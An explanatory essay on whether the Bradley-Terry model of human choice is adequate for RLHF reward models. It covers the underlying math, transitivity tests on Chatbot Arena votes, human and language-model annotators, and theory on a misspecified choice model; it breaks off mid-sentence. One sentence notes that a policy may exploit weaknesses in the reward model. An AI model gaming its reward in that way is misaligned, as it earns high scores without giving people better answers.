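# Is the Bradley-Terry model of human choice adequate for reinforcement learning from human feedback?

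## The Bradley-Terry model and what it assumes about people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems, mostly large language models, on people's judgements of which output is better. Developers use it because many of the qualities they want in an answer, such as politeness or a sensible tone, are hard to specify, and because most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The training needs a numerical reward, so developers convert the comparisons into one by assuming a model of how people choose. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that treats each choice as a noisy reading of a hidden score. Zermelo devised it in 1928 to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. If annotators, the people who make the comparisons, do not choose as the formula describes, the reward can be inaccurate.

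### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good human-written answers. They then sample pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask annotators which is better. In one pair from a public dataset, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One answer reads "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the reader to check for changes. The annotator's preference becomes one training example.

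From many such lines, developers fit a reward model. This is usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that produces a single number. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the original language model (the "policy", π) to earn high scores while staying close to the fine-tuned version it started from:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

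Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the second term measures how far the policy has drifted, and τ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Liu and colleagues note that without this penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

The assumption about people enters when developers fit the reward model. Its general form is Boltzmann-rational choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to interpret many kinds of feedback, from comparisons to a person switching a robot off. A person facing a set of options C picks option c with probability

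$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The rationality coefficient β governs how closely choice follows reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best option. With only two options, A and B, dividing top and bottom by exp(β r(A)) gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big)} = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big)$$

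where σ is the logistic function. With β set to 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model. An equivalent statement is that the log odds of choosing A over B (the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B) equal the difference between their scores. The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to a ranking of K items, on the supposition that a person picks the best item, then the best of what remains, and so on:

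$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(r(y_k))}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp(r(y_j))}$$

To fit the reward model, developers choose the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For n comparisons, in each of which an annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻, they minimise the logistic loss

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big)$$

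The loss is 0.69 for a pair with equal scores. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the gap between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. Doubling β and halving every score also leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons can't determine β separately from the scale of the scores, and the formula can omit β.

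The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes this as the most common objective for reward models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, makes the same assumption without training a separate reward model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) explains that DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the score with a quantity computed from the language model's probabilities.

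### A worked example

Suppose three answers A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, and β = 1.

| Comparison | Score gap (log odds) | Odds | Probability that the higher-scored answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| A against C | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |

The log odds add up (1 + 1 = 2), so we can calculate the third rate from the first two without asking an annotator. For a full ranking under Plackett-Luce, A has a 0.67 probability of coming first among the three, and B then has a 0.73 probability of beating C for second place. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. Even an annotator who fits the model exactly would produce a different ranking about half the time.

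### What the model commits one to

The model's most basic assumption is that each answer to a prompt has a single score, whichever answer it is compared with. Accuracy, brevity and tone must trade off at fixed rates. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different attributes decide different comparisons, such as accuracy in one and style in the next.

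The model also assumes that β is the same for every pair. Suppose annotators split evenly between two different answers, A and C, and suppose A′ is A with a spelling mistake corrected. Annotators comparing A and A′ might pick A′ 95% of the time, because nothing else distinguishes them. Bradley-Terry then requires A′ to beat C 95% of the time as well. That seems implausible, because correcting a spelling mistake should hardly matter when the answers differ in substance. A higher β for pairs that are easy to compare would accommodate this case, but the standard model doesn't allow β to vary.

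The model also assumes that everyone has the same β, which is just as strong a requirement. If the scores are again 2, 1 and 0, and half the annotators are careful (β = 3) while the other half choose at random (β = 0), each group fits the Boltzmann formula exactly. Together, they choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C only 75%. From the first two rates, the model would predict 88% for A over C.

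Those pooled rates still satisfy a looser condition called strong stochastic transitivity: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. Bradley-Terry implies this condition because the sum of two positive score gaps exceeds either one. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A then beat C at least half the time. The lecture slides *Random Utility Models 2* note that a mixture of logistic choosers can violate even this weaker condition.

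A stricter consequence is that log odds sum to zero around any cycle. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give an equivalent version, the product rule:

$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A) = P(A \succ C)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(B \succ A)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must be exactly as probable as the reverse cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example where this fails, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A two-thirds of the time each. Each comparison has log odds of log 2, so the log odds round the cycle sum to 3 log 2, about 2.1. No assignment of scores can reproduce this, because score differences round a cycle always sum to zero. Three equal groups of annotators who reliably hold the rankings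 ABC, BCA and CAB would produce this pattern, even though each annotator is consistent. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the logistic loss is lowest when all three answers have the same score, so the fitted model predicts an even split for every pair.

Fitting the model also discards evidence of cycles. For a given set of pairings, the fitted scores depend only on each item's total wins, a property that Hamilton and colleagues trace to Bühlmann and Huber (1963). Reversing every result in a cycle therefore changes neither the totals nor the scores. To find out whether annotators have cyclic preferences, researchers have to examine the comparisons themselves, as those testing the transitivity and cycle conditions have done.

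The last commitment, independence of irrelevant alternatives, concerns choices among three or more options. It requires the odds between A and B to stay the same whatever else is on offer. The economist Gérard Debreu objected to it in 1960, in a review of the book in which the psychologist Duncan Luce had proposed it. Blavatskyy (2024), in *Debreu's choice model*, recounts the objection in its now familiar form. A traveller is equally likely to take a car or a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. The car ought to keep its 50%, with the two buses sharing the rest. Luce's rule gives each option a third. (Debreu's own example used a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's eighth symphony under two conductors.)

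In RLHF, the buses would correspond to two nearly identical answers in a list that an annotator ranks. Blavatskyy builds a model that accommodates Debreu's objection. It changes the probabilities for choices among three options but keeps the Bradley-Terry form for choices between two. The objection therefore applies more directly to Plackett-Luce, and to picking the best of several answers, than to pairwise comparison.

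### The case for the model

Convenience is one reason to adopt the formula despite all this, but there are also three principled arguments for it.

The oldest derivation comes from Luce, who in 1959 started from an axiom about choice. If S is a subset of the full set of options T, the probability of choosing an item from S should equal its probability of being chosen from T, rescaled so that the probabilities within S sum to one. Hamilton and colleagues show that this axiom holds exactly when every item has a positive weight and people choose in proportion to the weights. For two items, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The derivation depends on the axiom, which Luce defended for simple decisions. He conceded that in complex decisions the result is likely to depend on how people group the options along the way. Comparing two long answers to a technical question looks more like a complex decision.

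The formula can also be derived from how an annotator perceives answers. Suppose each answer has a true utility for the annotator, who perceives it with some random error and picks whichever answer seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, their difference follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. The Gumbel is a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random draws. Thompson and Singh proposed in 1967 that it applies if an impression of quality reflects the strongest of many small stimuli. If the impression reflects their average instead, the error is normal and the result is the Thurstone-Mosteller model. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data very similarly, so the exact shape of the noise is probably not the main worry. Independence is more doubtful, because the errors for two answers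 in the same style both depend on how the annotator feels about that style, just as the errors for the two buses both depend on how the traveller feels about buses that morning.

Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann distribution with a maximum-entropy argument. They assume a person who settles for good-enough options, so the average reward of the person's choices is some amount ε below the best available. Many distributions over choices have that average. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most spread-out one, because it builds in no further information, and that one is the Boltzmann distribution. A smaller ε corresponds to a larger β.

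This is a good reason to use the formula when one knows nothing about a person except the average shortfall. It is weaker support for using the formula as RLHF does, because the derivation fixes β for one set of options at a time. With a score gap of 1 and β = 1, the average shortfall is about 0.27. With a gap of 0.5, choosing by coin toss gives an average shortfall of only 0.25, so a person with a constant shortfall of 0.27 would have to choose worse than randomly. Assuming a constant average shortfall ε is therefore different from assuming a constant β, as reward models do. Hamilton and colleagues also report that Luce doubted whether maximum entropy applied to choice.

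*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) offers a more modest defence, calling the model "deliberately minimal" and treating it as a local approximation to a complicated process. On that view, using the model doesn't require believing that human values are a single number, only that the approximation is good enough for its purpose.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that the Bradley-Terry model is adequate. They argue that people depart from their best option in systematic ways, for instance through framing effects and anchoring, and that random noise around a score cannot represent errors that consistently lean to one side. The formula may still fit such choices well. If annotators reliably prefer a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, a reward model can reproduce their choices by giving confidence a high score.

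### Doubts in the field, and three standards of adequacy

Other researchers have made similar complaints about feedback models in general. The organisers of *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2024, wrote that current methods mostly rely on "highly questionable assumptions" about what feedback means. The examples they gave on the ICML (2024) workshop page were that people act rationally, give unbiased feedback and all hold similar opinions. They added that researchers often reuse simple models of feedback without asking whether they suit the task. Neither text names the Bradley-Terry model, but the complaints about rationality and uniform annotators apply to its usual use in RLHF.

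ICML held the *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)* in Vancouver in July 2025, and its programme included a talk on a context-dependent model of choice. There seems to have been no third workshop in 2026. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) count 44 accepted workshops but name only 43, and MoFA is not among those named. The most similar workshop that year was ICML's *Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which invited work on disagreement between annotators.

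Whether the assumption is adequate depends on the standard, and there are at least three. The first is that the model's predicted probabilities match how often annotators prefer one answer to another, including in comparisons it was not fitted to. The second is that the model recovers the right reward, or at least the right ranking, so that the answers people really value more get higher scores. The third is that a system gives better answers after reinforcement learning has trained it to get high scores.

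A model can meet one of these standards and miss another. For the mixture of careful and random annotators, with equal numbers of comparisons per pair, the best Bradley-Terry scores rank A, B and C correctly but fail on fit. They predict that A beats B 67% of the time and C 80% of the time, while the true rates are 73% and 75%. For the annotators who favour confidence, the model fits closely but gets the ranking wrong. Violations of the model's assumptions can also distort the ranking. The trained system also depends on which answers the policy comes to produce. Many small errors in the reward model may do little harm if they affect only answers the policy never gives, while a single large error can do a good deal of harm if it affects answers the policy learns to give.

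## What recorded choices show

Researchers who have many votes on the same pairs can check the Bradley-Terry model's fit directly by comparing the observed win rates with those that a single set of scores would produce. Such data are scarce for individual answers but exist for whole language models, from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors read answers from two models and vote for the better one.

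### Votes on Chatbot Arena

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analysed 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Xing dropped the ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and every pair of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group that remained had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Under Bradley-Terry, 31 score gaps determine the log odds for all 74 pairs, so the votes can deviate from Bradley-Terry in 43 independent ways.

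Xing then split the observed log odds into a part that some set of scores can reproduce and a remainder, the cyclic component, that no scores can. The cyclic component made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size with each pair weighted by its votes. Some of this must be noise, since a few hundred votes give only a rough estimate of a win rate. To estimate how much, Xing ran a bootstrap test that fit Bradley-Terry scores to the real votes, used those scores to simulate the same number of votes for each pair, and recomputed the cyclic share. Over 2,000 repetitions, the simulated share averaged 2.5% and reached the observed 4.2% in only 0.8% of them (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test gave nearly the same result (p = 0.007). Single scores for the models, plus independent noise, are therefore unlikely to have produced these votes.

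The misfit is small, however. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed win rates, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Xing's rough correction for sampling noise removes more than half of that loss, leaving 0.0013 bits. An error of 2 percentage points in every predicted rate near 50% would cause about the same loss. No single cycle stands out either, so the evidence for the misfit comes from all the cycles combined.

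The result holds with a minimum of 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). It weakens to p = 0.06 on the same pairs when Xing counts ties as half a win for each side, and it disappears when the analysis also includes pairs with few votes. Xing suggests that ties dilute the signal because counting them pulls every log odds towards zero. That is plausible, but the rejection still depends on how one treats ties, which make up nearly a third of the data.

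The test also does not identify what causes the cyclic component. The votes come from many people and prompts, and pooling them can create such a component even if every voter fits the formula, as in the earlier mixture of careful and random annotators. Pooling prompts could have the same effect if one model is better at code and another at prose. Xing's explanation is that voters notice some differences in quality more readily than others, and the results are consistent with this but also with other explanations. Arena scores whole models, whereas a reward model scores individual answers to a prompt, so Bradley-Terry could fail for models and still hold for answers.

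An earlier study of Arena votes seems more favourable to the Bradley-Terry model, but it tested a weaker condition. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) examined 244,978 match-ups between 57 models and found 393 three-way cycles in the majority votes. If every pair had met, random voting would have produced cycles in about a quarter of the 29,260 possible groups of three, so the votes are clearly not random. But the count uses only which model won each majority, so it would miss win rates that are in a consistent order but don't match any set of Bradley-Terry scores.

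### How consistent individuals are

Pooled votes can't show whether one person chooses as the formula describes. To test that, researchers need many choices by the same person, preferably on a task where they know the true gap between the options. Xing reanalysed such an experiment, in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap in quality, which ranged from zero to three steps.

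Pooled choices followed a logistic curve in the size of the gap, as the Boltzmann formula predicts. The curve's steepness, which corresponds to β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. At a gap of one step, the least sensitive participant would pick the better bar about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. Xing notes that the difference might come from attention, effort or eyesight. Whatever the source, a model with one β for everyone does not describe these participants accurately.

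Response times gave more information than choices about how much better one bar was than the other. A single choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The response time gave 0.035 bits about the gap, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. More choices would not fully make up for this, because a win rate depends on the gap multiplied by the person's sensitivity, and win rates alone can't be used to separate the two. An extra second spent looking at one bar went with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full step in quality. But people may look longer at what they are already about to choose, so the gaze need not have caused the choice.

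*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest on real AI responses, a task closer to RLHF than judging the angle of a bar. Participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored personal information. The researchers had used a language model to select pairs that differed substantially. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

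The annotators judged 75 comparisons twice and preferred the same answer both times in 51 of them (68.0%). They were consistent in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called one answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had first called it only slightly better. The researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable, so they tested their reward models only on the strong ones.

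For a sense of scale, suppose a person picks a given answer with probability p on each occasion, independently. The two choices then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which equals 68% when p is 0.8. In Bradley-Terry terms that is a score gap of about 1.4. The conversion is rough, because p surely varies between pairs, and because participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to a tie and not a reversal. With so few comparisons, the difference between slight and strong preferences could also be due to chance.

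Much of this fits a noisy-choice model. People change their minds about the same pair, and in the bar experiment they chose the better option more reliably as the gap grew, roughly along the logistic curve. But the assumption of a common β doesn't fit. Standard reward-model training makes this problem worse by recording a slight preference and a strong one as the same label. And if each pair has only one label, from one of many annotators, the data can't show whether individual people waver or different people disagree.

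### The dispute over cyclic preferences

Psychologists had studied such reversals long before RLHF. In 1969 Amos Tversky attributed them to "inherent variability or momentary fluctuation in the evaluative process" (quoted in Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober) and concluded that researchers should define preference in terms of probabilities. He then looked for people whose majority choices formed cycles, which would violate weak stochastic transitivity.

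Ranyard and Taylor note in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that Tversky presented evidence of intransitive preferences in two settings, including choices between simple lotteries. Neighboring lotteries in the series differed only slightly in the chance of winning, so a person might ignore that difference and choose the larger prize. The chances at the two ends of the series differed too much to ignore, so the same person might choose the safer lottery there. Each choice is sensible by itself, but together they form a cycle. An annotator might similarly ignore small differences in accuracy and choose the response with the better style, but choose the more accurate response when the difference is large.

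Regenwetter and his co-authors challenged the evidence in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), where they reconsidered Tversky's data along with those of more than 20 other studies of humans and animals. They concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals was lacking. Their alternative is a mixture model, in which a person has a perfectly consistent ranking at any given moment but the ranking changes from one moment to the next. For any three options, the choice rates must then satisfy a triangle inequality, which *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* gives as

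$$P(x \succ y) + P(y \succ z) - P(x \succ z) \le 1$$

With up to five options, some mixture of rankings can always produce choice rates that satisfy every such inequality. The earlier cycle, in which each answer beats the next two-thirds of the time, just satisfies them, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If one person kept switching among the three rankings that produce this cycle, their majority choices would be cyclic even though they never held a cyclic preference.

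The two sides were therefore using different tests. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, treat the mixture model and weak stochastic transitivity as two established criteria for transitive preference, and a person can pass one and fail the other. Later experiments have also weakened Tversky's case. According to *Risky decision making*, recent attempts to replicate the study did not find the pattern he reported. Ranyard and Taylor review six replications of the lottery task and say that the early ones supported his finding, while more recent research casts doubt on it.

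This supports the idea that people have coherent preferences, but it supports Bradley-Terry much less. The formula requires one set of scores with independent noise around it, which doesn't describe a person whose whole ranking shifts, even if each ranking is transitive. The failed replications give the formula more support, since they suggest that majority cycles are uncommon when individuals choose between lotteries. But the absence of cycles shows only that the choices have an order, not that the log odds are additive, as the formula requires.

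### AI models as annotators

AI models can also act as annotators, and they are easier to test than people because researchers can repeat a question as often as they like. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open-weight language models four tasks. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two cities was larger, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly, using four prompt wordings and presenting the two items in both orders.

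The researchers tested strong stochastic transitivity, which any model with single scores and independent, identically distributed noise must satisfy:

1. Give each item a Borda score, its average win rate against the other items, and put every set of three items in order of these scores.
2. Measure how far the win rate of the top item over the bottom one falls short of the larger of the other two rates, and average this deficit over all the triples.
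3. Fit a curve that predicts win rates from gaps in Borda score. The curve may have any shape as long as it never falls, so the test doesn't depend on the logistic formula.
4. Simulate 1,000 sets of choices from the curve and count how often the deficit is as large as the one observed.

The researchers rejected the single ordering in nearly all cases. In one, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Pooling different prompts was not the cause, because the deficit was still significantly larger than noise would produce when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. On average, the excess over noise was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is detectable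 but hardly matters.

Chawla and colleagues explain the results by supposing that a language model contains several consistent orderings and switches between them, much like the people in Regenwetter's mixture model. Their test can't establish this, because a random utility model with correlated noise can fail it too. In the earlier spelling-mistake example, the errors in judging A and its corrected version A′ are nearly identical and cancel out, so A′ beats A 95% of the time but beats the evenly matched rival C only about half the time. That violates strong stochastic transitivity, even though each answer has a single score. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish correlated noise from multiple orderings.

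Their own estimates suggest that multiple orderings are not the whole explanation. When they fitted a mixture of up to five orderings to Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas, one ordering received essentially all the weight. Yet Gemma failed the transitivity test there, with an excess deficit of about 3 points. If the fitted mixture is right, something other than switching between orderings must have caused that failure.

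They also fitted the mixture to human choices from the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, represented a preference for sparing children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, represented a preference for sparing doctors, executives and other high-status people at the expense of children and pregnant women. The remaining 15% fit neither pattern. The analysis did not test transitivity, and the researchers had no independent check that the components correspond to real groups of people. Still, if the split is roughly right, a single set of scores for all respondents would mostly reflect the larger group and hide a minority that wants nearly the opposite.

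### Why ordinary preference data can hardly test the model

The data that developers use for RLHF are mostly unsuitable for these tests. If a prompt has only two answers, the model can match any choice rate by adjusting the gap between their scores. Choices can contradict the model only when annotators compare at least three answers to the same prompt in a closed loop (A with B, B with C, and A with C).

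A cycle, in which an annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, is weak evidence against Bradley-Terry if each pair was labeled only once. An annotator who fits the model exactly would produce a cycle about 13% of the time when comparing three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Repeated labels of the same pairs are needed to tell whether a cycle reflects chance or a real pattern, but developers generally prefer to spend their annotation budget on new pairs.

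A larger dataset doesn't solve the problem. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to some 300,000 questions. Nearly all of them come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has a higher score. Preferences derived from a numerical score can't form a cycle, even if the readers' own preferences did. Jahan and colleagues examined transitivity in AI judges instead, and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A noisy Bradley-Terry chooser might produce rates this high, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the researchers set the judges' randomness to its minimum and took the majority of three runs.

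Developers commonly check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret. On a sample of Jahan and colleagues' data, GPT-4o predicted 69% of the human choices and a simple linear model predicted 68%. The errors could come from inconsistent annotators, poor predictors or preferences that no score can represent.

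*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) points out that finding no intransitivity in a preference dataset is not evidence that transitivity holds. The usual tests assume transitivity and reject it only if the data strongly contradict it, so a small dataset will pass almost automatically. Toyoda's test instead assumes that weak stochastic transitivity fails somewhere, and rejects that assumption only if every set of three items is clearly transitive.

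Toyoda's test needs many labels per pair. At the 5% level, its statistic has to exceed 4.23. With one label per pair it can't exceed 1.39, so no such dataset could pass. Even if annotators were unanimous, each pair would need at least four labels. If the better answer won 60% of the comparisons in every pair, each pair would need about 105. Toyoda's simulations give every pair the same number of labels, between 100 and 900, and the method doesn't yet cover data in which some pairs have none. Passing the test would also establish only weak transitivity, which is necessary for Bradley-Terry but not sufficient.

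## What a wrong choice model does to the learned reward

Ordinary preference data can hardly show whether the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, so it matters how much harm a wrong model would do. Much of the theory on this question comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward from demonstrations, such as recordings of a person flying a simulated spacecraft. RLHF uses comparisons rather than demonstrations, but inverse reinforcement learning algorithms usually also assume that people's choices are Boltzmann-rational.

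### Results for demonstrations

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of the person guarantees a nearly correct reward. Parameters θ describe the reward, and the algorithm assumes a model π̃ that gives the probability of each action in each situation, given θ. It chooses the parameters θ̃ that make the person's demonstrations most probable. The person's true parameters are θ\*, and their actual behavior follows π\*. The error in the human model is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from π\* to π̃, which is zero if the two assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ.

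In the worst case, a small error in the human model is enough to ruin the reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model, any dataset and any ε > 0, there is a possible person whose most likely actions are the recorded ones and whose behaviour diverges from the model by less than ε in every situation, yet

$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sup_{\theta,\theta'}\|\theta - \theta'\|^2$$

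The squared error is more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct such a person by greatly raising the probability of the exact actions in the dataset, but only within windows so narrow that overall behaviour hardly changes. They consider this unlikely in practice, because a real person's biases aren't specific to the actions that happen to end up in a dataset.

The outlook is better if π\* and π̃ are both strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that the log probability of any action, plotted against θ, curves downward everywhere at a rate of at least some c > 0. Roughly, once an increase in a reward parameter has made an action less popular, a further increase can't make it popular again. Under this condition,

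$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

where the average on the left is over datasets and the one on the right is over the situations the person encounters. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound. The condition can fail even in simple problems, and Hong and colleagues give a navigation task in which it does.

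They also checked the relationship with 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's position. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers pooled the recordings, trained a single policy to imitate them, and treated it as the true model of human play. They then moved the assumed model in steps from near-perfect play towards this policy, and the error in the inferred position fell as the model got closer to it. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the experiment involved one parameter and one averaged player, and only tested changes that moved the assumed model straight towards the true one.

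Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the choice model do no harm, given unlimited data. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the optimal policies as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. The person's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. An algorithm that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no misspecification, because it treats every action it observes as one of the best.

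The Boltzmann assumption is less robust to error if the reward has to rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate proved that the ranking is then guaranteed to be right only if the error is confined to β. This stricter standard seems closer to what RLHF needs, because the penalty for drifting from the original model usually keeps the policy from reaching the highest-scoring answers, so the scores of other answers matter too.

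### What carries over to comparisons

Hong and colleagues' worst case doesn't apply directly to pairwise comparisons. It depends on continuous actions, where a large change can be hidden in a narrow range of actions, and a comparison has only two outcomes.

Their bound carries over in a modified form. With unlimited data, the same argument works if the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is strongly concave when averaged over all pairs. That holds if the comparisons link all the answers and the scores stay within a fixed range. For three answers that annotators compare equally often, the concavity constant c is the smallest value of σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) over the possible score gaps d. If no gap exceeds 2, c is about 0.105 and the squared error in the scores is at most 19 times the error in the choice model. If gaps can reach 5, the factor is about 300. The guarantee is therefore weak when some preferences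 are nearly unanimous. It also guarantees the correct order of two answers only if their true scores are far enough apart.

The tolerance that Skalse and Abate found carries over less well to comparisons, because their result requires that the assumed model could have produced the observed behaviour. This is easy to satisfy with demonstrations, because every policy that gives each action a positive probability has some reward that reproduces it. But Bradley-Terry scores can't reproduce every set of win rates among three answers. So even if annotators choose the better answer most of the time in every comparison, the fitted scores may still put the answers in the wrong order.

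### A Bradley-Terry fit ranks by average win rate

To see how, suppose that annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, that the data are unlimited, and that each answer has its own freely adjustable score. If answer i beats answer j at a rate p_ij, the fitted scores minimise

$$L(r) = -\sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij}\,\log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

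$$\sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij} = \sum_{j \ne i} \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The fitted model thus matches each answer's average win rate, even if every pairwise rate it predicts is wrong. Adding σ(r_i − r_i), which equals one half, to both sides turns the right-hand side into f(r_i), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r_j) over all the answers. Since f is the same for every answer and increases with t, the fit ranks the answers by average win rate, or Borda score.

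The derivation does not require annotators to follow the Bradley-Terry model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the matching of average win rates back to Zermelo and proves a version in which some answers are compared more often than others. The ranking then depends on a weighted average of win rates that counts frequent opponents more.

Xing gives an example in which a wrong choice model makes the learned reward rank answers in the wrong order. Answers A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, but annotators notice some differences more easily than others, so β varies between pairs.

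| Comparison | True score gap | β | Observed win rate of the first | Win rate from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

A majority of annotators picks the better answer in every comparison, preferring A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. But B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, so the best Bradley-Terry scores (about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C) put B first. If annotators had never seen C, the fit would have ranked A above B. Adding a second copy of C would raise B's average to 72% and leave A's at 60%. The ranking therefore depends on which other answers are in the dataset.

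Such a reversal can't happen if the win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under that condition, if A usually beats B, A also does at least as well as B against every other answer, so A's average must be higher. Xing's rates violate the condition because A beats C less often than B does. The pooled rates of careful and random annotators in the earlier example satisfy it, so the ranking stayed correct even though pooling spoiled the fit. If the ranking is what matters, testing for strong stochastic transitivity is therefore more useful than testing for exact fit.

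The example is also extreme. Its annotators are ten times as sensitive to the difference between B and C as to the one between A and C, and the cyclic component makes up 31% of the squared log odds, compared with about 4% in the Arena votes. A much smaller departure from the Bradley-Terry model could still reverse the ranking of two answers with nearly equal win rates.

### What choices cannot separate

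One might hope to fix this with a more flexible model, but Xing proves that choices alone don't contain enough information. Xing writes the log odds of a choice as

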